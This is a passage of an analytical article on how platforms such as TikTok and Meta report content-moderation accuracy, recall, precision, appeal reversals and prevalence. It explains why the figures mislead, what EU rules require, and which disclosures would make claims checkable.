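| Share of removed posts that came down before a user report | Caught, false alarms, reported misses | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Precision | Caught, false alarms | 94.7% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| Share of deletions reversed on appeal | Caught, false alarms | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
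| Accuracy of all decisions | All four | 99.85% | 99.64% | 99.36% |
| Harmful share of views, if labellers understand the disguises | Missed, rightly left alone | 0.10% | 0.31% | 0.59% |
| Harmful share of views, if they don't | Missed, rightly left alone | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.03% |

Recall falls by more than half from left to right, while the share removed before a report barely changes. Of the measures that platforms commonly publish, only prevalence changes much with the extra misses, and only if the labellers understand the disguises. If they don't, measured prevalence falls by more than two thirds while the number of misses rises nearly sixfold.

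### TikTok's 96.3%

In April 2026 TikTok published its first report under the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed 96.3% of the content it took down for breaking its rules before a user reported it. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal* likewise describes the figure as a share of content "ultimately removed" under the hate speech rules. But an Al Jazeera article, *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), changed it to a share of all hate speech in the fourth quarter of 2025.

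That change of denominator turns a statistic about removals into a claim about recall. Suppose one platform has 1,000 hateful videos and removes 963 of them unprompted and the other 37 after reports. Another has 10,000 hateful videos, also removes 963 unprompted and 37 after reports, and leaves 9,000 up. Both can truthfully say that they made 96.3% of their removals unprompted, but the recall of their own detection is 96.3% on the first platform and 9.6% on the second.

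The figure puts an upper limit on recall. If all the removals were correct, TikTok's own detection can't have caught more than 96.3% of the hate speech, because it missed the other 3.7% of removals and users found them. Confirmed reports give the same upper limit, and the figure sets no lower limit on recall.

The rate can also rise without better detection, for example if users report less. In TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for the second half of 2020, the equivalent figure for hateful behaviour was 72.9%, and TikTok acknowledged that hate speech was still hard to detect proactively. Its detection may well have improved since then, but the rate would also rise if posters shifted towards disguises that few users recognise or report.

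According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*, 41 outside organisations tested several platforms in late 2025 by submitting 3,356 notices of suspected illegal hate speech, and the platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content. This figure isn't comparable with TikTok's 96.3% because it covers all the participating platforms and measures how they responded to notices, not whether they would have found the posts themselves.

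It doesn't reliably measure how many notices platforms wrongly ignored either. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) notes that every platform tested except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel. The exercise was designed to check whether platforms kept their promise to review at least half of the notices within 24 hours, which they could do without detecting any hateful posts themselves.

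### Facebook's detection rate and the 2021 leak

The share of removed content that a platform finds before users report it can be much higher than the share of all violating content it acts on. Facebook reported in 2021 that, of the hate speech it removed, it found about 97% before users reported it. Documents leaked that year by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included an internal estimate that Facebook acted on only 3 to 5% of hate speech, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October.

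Both figures could be true. If a platform removes 40 of 1,000 hateful posts, 39 of them before anyone reported them, its published detection rate is 97.5% and its recall is 4%. Facebook responded that prevalence was the better measure, and that hate speech made up about 0.05% of views. That could also be true, since hateful posts can be a tiny share of what people see even when the platform removes few of them. The internal figure was an estimate that depended on samples and labels outsiders couldn't inspect.

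*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) opens with a statistic from Haugen's documents about errors in the other direction, made by the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.

### Precision and appeals

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now publishes precision figures. Its *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of content the company has acted on, sometimes with two people judging each item and a third settling disagreements. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Because the samples exclude posts that Meta left alone, they can't show what violating content it missed.

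Wrongful removals look much rarer as a share of all posts than as a share of removed posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one in ten removed posts was taken down by mistake, and that these mistakes affected fewer than one in a thousand posts overall. The second figure would look small for almost any platform that leaves most posts up.

Precision can also improve when a platform acts only on the clearest cases. According to the Al Jazeera article, Meta removed 2.6 million hateful posts from its two main platforms in the last quarter of 2025, down from 13.2 million a year earlier, as it moved away from proactive detection. Social Media Today argues that in reducing its mistakes, Meta has exposed more people to harmful content. The fall in removals fits that argument but doesn't prove it, because looser rules or less hateful posting would also reduce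 removals.

A quarterly average can hide short failures too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that false positives more than doubled for a very brief period in late 2025 because of a bug.

In response to criticism, TikTok offers its appeal results as evidence of accuracy, noting that it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. IT-Online reports global totals of about 8.4 million videos restored out of 175.3 million removed, or 4.8%.

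Agarwal and colleagues show that such a figure is a minimum for wrongful removals. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself admits was wrong, and people who never appealed may have been wronged too. TikTok's precision was therefore at most about 95%, under two conditions:

- The reinstated videos have to come from the same group of removals. If TikTok counts reinstatements in the quarter when they happen, some belong to earlier removals.
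- The reversals have to be real admissions of error. A platform may also restore a video because its rules changed or because the user supplied new evidence.

The second condition needn't hold perfectly. If TikTok had promised 97% precision, the reinstatements would show that it missed the target unless more than 37% of them weren't real admissions of error. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even percentage so readers can judge whether it is plausible.

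A low reversal rate on appeal is weak evidence that moderation is accurate, especially if software also handles the appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people whom Meta's AI had banned by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. If the second system repeats the first one's error, it rejects a valid appeal, and the published error count leaves out the mistake. The count also leaves out disguised material that the system missed, because there was no removal to appeal.

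### Prevalence and who measures it

Meta reports prevalence as a share of views, so the measure includes harmful posts that stayed up long enough for people to see them. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in enforcement.

Meta had announced in March that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence in its next reports, so part of the reported fall in prevalence could come from the change in measurement. These tools may also miss the same disguised posts that the moderation model misses.

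Changes in human labelling can move the prevalence figure just as much. Instagram's prevalence for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and new review procedures. The two ranges don't overlap, so a reader relying on them alone would conclude that nudity had become more common. The ranges account for sampling error but not for changes in what labellers recognise.

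### Three meanings of "accuracy"

TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.1% for its automated moderation in the second half of 2024. Its global proactive removal rate for the last quarter of 2025 was also 99.1%, but that is a different measure, the share of removals made before anyone reported the content.

A company can calculate "accuracy" in at least three ways. In the running example with 30% of harmful posts disguised, precision is 93.2%, the share of deletions that survive appeal is 98.6%, and the share of all decisions that are correct is 99.64%. Recall is 69% whichever formula is used. Only the last of the three includes misses, and they barely affect it. An accuracy figure without its formula can't be compared with any other, even the same company's figure from another year if the formula has changed.

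### Meta's comparison of AI with human reviewers

*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had been a mess. They said the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts they shouldn't (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

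The two accounts may both be right, because Meta's statement doesn't define a mistake. Suppose human reviewers catch 800 of 1,000 harmful posts and wrongly remove 50 harmless ones. A system that finds 10% more violations catches 880. If "mistakes" means only wrongful removals, the system makes about 44. If it also includes misses, the reviewers make 250 mistakes and the system makes about 218. The system misses 120 harmful posts, so about 98 of its mistakes are wrongful removals, nearly twice as many as the reviewers make.

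The average could also hide worse results in some languages. If 90% of the reviewers' mistakes were in English, and the system made 20% fewer mistakes than they did in English but 50% more in other languages, the total would still be 13% lower. The number of mistakes can also rise even when each decision is more reliable. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but makes 20% more decisions will make about 4% more mistakes overall.

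The claim of 10% more violations has no baseline. Recall could have risen from 60% to 66%, or from 6% to 6.6%. The figure also depends on where Meta found the test posts. If they had all been flagged by an existing system or reported by a user, the test contained few of the disguises that currently get past both the system and users.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible standard for most posts, but if the reviewers don't know a code either, the AI's failure to catch it would be counted as a correct decision. Meta says the systems understand rapidly changing code words and slang, but its example is a fake shop that the AI recognised by its copied logo, low prices and suspicious web address. That example is not evidence that the AI can detect coded hate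 speech.

Earlier claims were much larger. Meta (2026) announced in March that AI had caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams while reducing the error rate by more than 60%. The November averages suggest that this was one of the best results rather than a typical one, although the tests may have differed in other ways.

To make its claim checkable, Meta would have to publish the four counts for people and for AI on the same posts, broken down by language and policy. The posts would have to include a random sample of those that no system or user had flagged. Meta would also have to say how many posts there were and who labelled them. If 10% of removals by people and 8.7% of removals by AI are wrong, a 13% reduction, the margin of error is at least as large as the difference until the sample includes about 3,900 removals from each. Comparing them separately in each language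 would require a sample of that size for each language.

The employees' statements are a good reason to look closely at moderation outside English, but they can't show how common wrongful removals are. To measure that, independent speakers of each language would have to judge random samples of removals, released by Meta, from before and after the change. The total number of removals also matters, because the employees may be seeing more mistakes because the systems make more decisions.

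### What regulators require

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation. According to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*, the reports must cover the accuracy of automated systems, and the largest platforms and search engines must publish them twice a year. A common template has applied to data collected since 1 July 2025.

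*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) explains that reports under the template must now give accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and by language. But the wording Agarwal and colleagues cite requires these figures "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, that makes recall meaningless, because recall is always 100% on a sample of removed content. The wording doesn't require platforms to sample content they left up as well.

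Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy or make platforms set a target in advance, so there may be no promise to test the results against. If a platform calculates its accuracy from complaints, successful appeals can't serve as an independent check, because both figures come from the same data. The Act does require platforms to disclose their methods, so the methods section is the first place to look for the sample behind a recall figure. However, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms didn't clearly explain how they compiled their statistics.

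The first reports under the template were not reliable enough to accept without checking. Trujillo and colleagues examined the reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even counting every business and foreign tourist, the total could only be about 28.5 million.

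In its December 2024 codes of practice, the UK regulator Ofcom asks certain services to scan for known child abuse images and to balance precision against recall when configuring the software. The software matches images against a database, so the measure doesn't require anyone to test recall on disguised text.

### What civil-liberties and anti-hate groups ask for

York and McSherry write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, which has argued since 2020 that automated moderation should be transparent and easy to appeal. These demands mainly concern false alarms. Someone who loses an account needs to know why and needs a way to reach a reviewer who might overturn the decision. Published reversal rates and precision by language would help show whether these protections work.

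CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, is more concerned with hateful posts that moderation misses. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission to the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, it warns that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make them look harmless. It also asks whether language models can enforce the rules in usernames, comments and audio, and whether platforms treat accounts with many followers like any others. Better appeals for removed posts would do little for the people targeted by hateful posts that stay up, who need to know recall on coded material in each place where it appears.

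The two sets of demands conflict when a platform reacts to a newly discovered code by flagging every post that contains it. That would raise recall, but it would also remove posts by people explaining or condemning the code, some of them members of the group it attacks. CyberWell itself argues that systems need context to tell harmful posts from permitted ones. Both groups therefore have a reason to ask for tests that include harmless lookalikes, because neither a reversal rate nor a count of removed hate speech can replace such tests.

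### A checklist for published claims

A claim about moderation quality is worth relying on only if the company also publishes:

- the prevalence of harmful posts in the sample, and whether it counts posts or views
- the threshold that produced the flags, and whether the live system uses the same one
- the source of the labels, including whether the labellers knew the communities concerned and whether they saw the model's decision first
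- recall on disguised messages, next to recall on plain versions of the same messages
- the false-alarm rate on harmless lookalikes, separately from the rate on ordinary posts
- an interval for each rate, with the number of posts behind it
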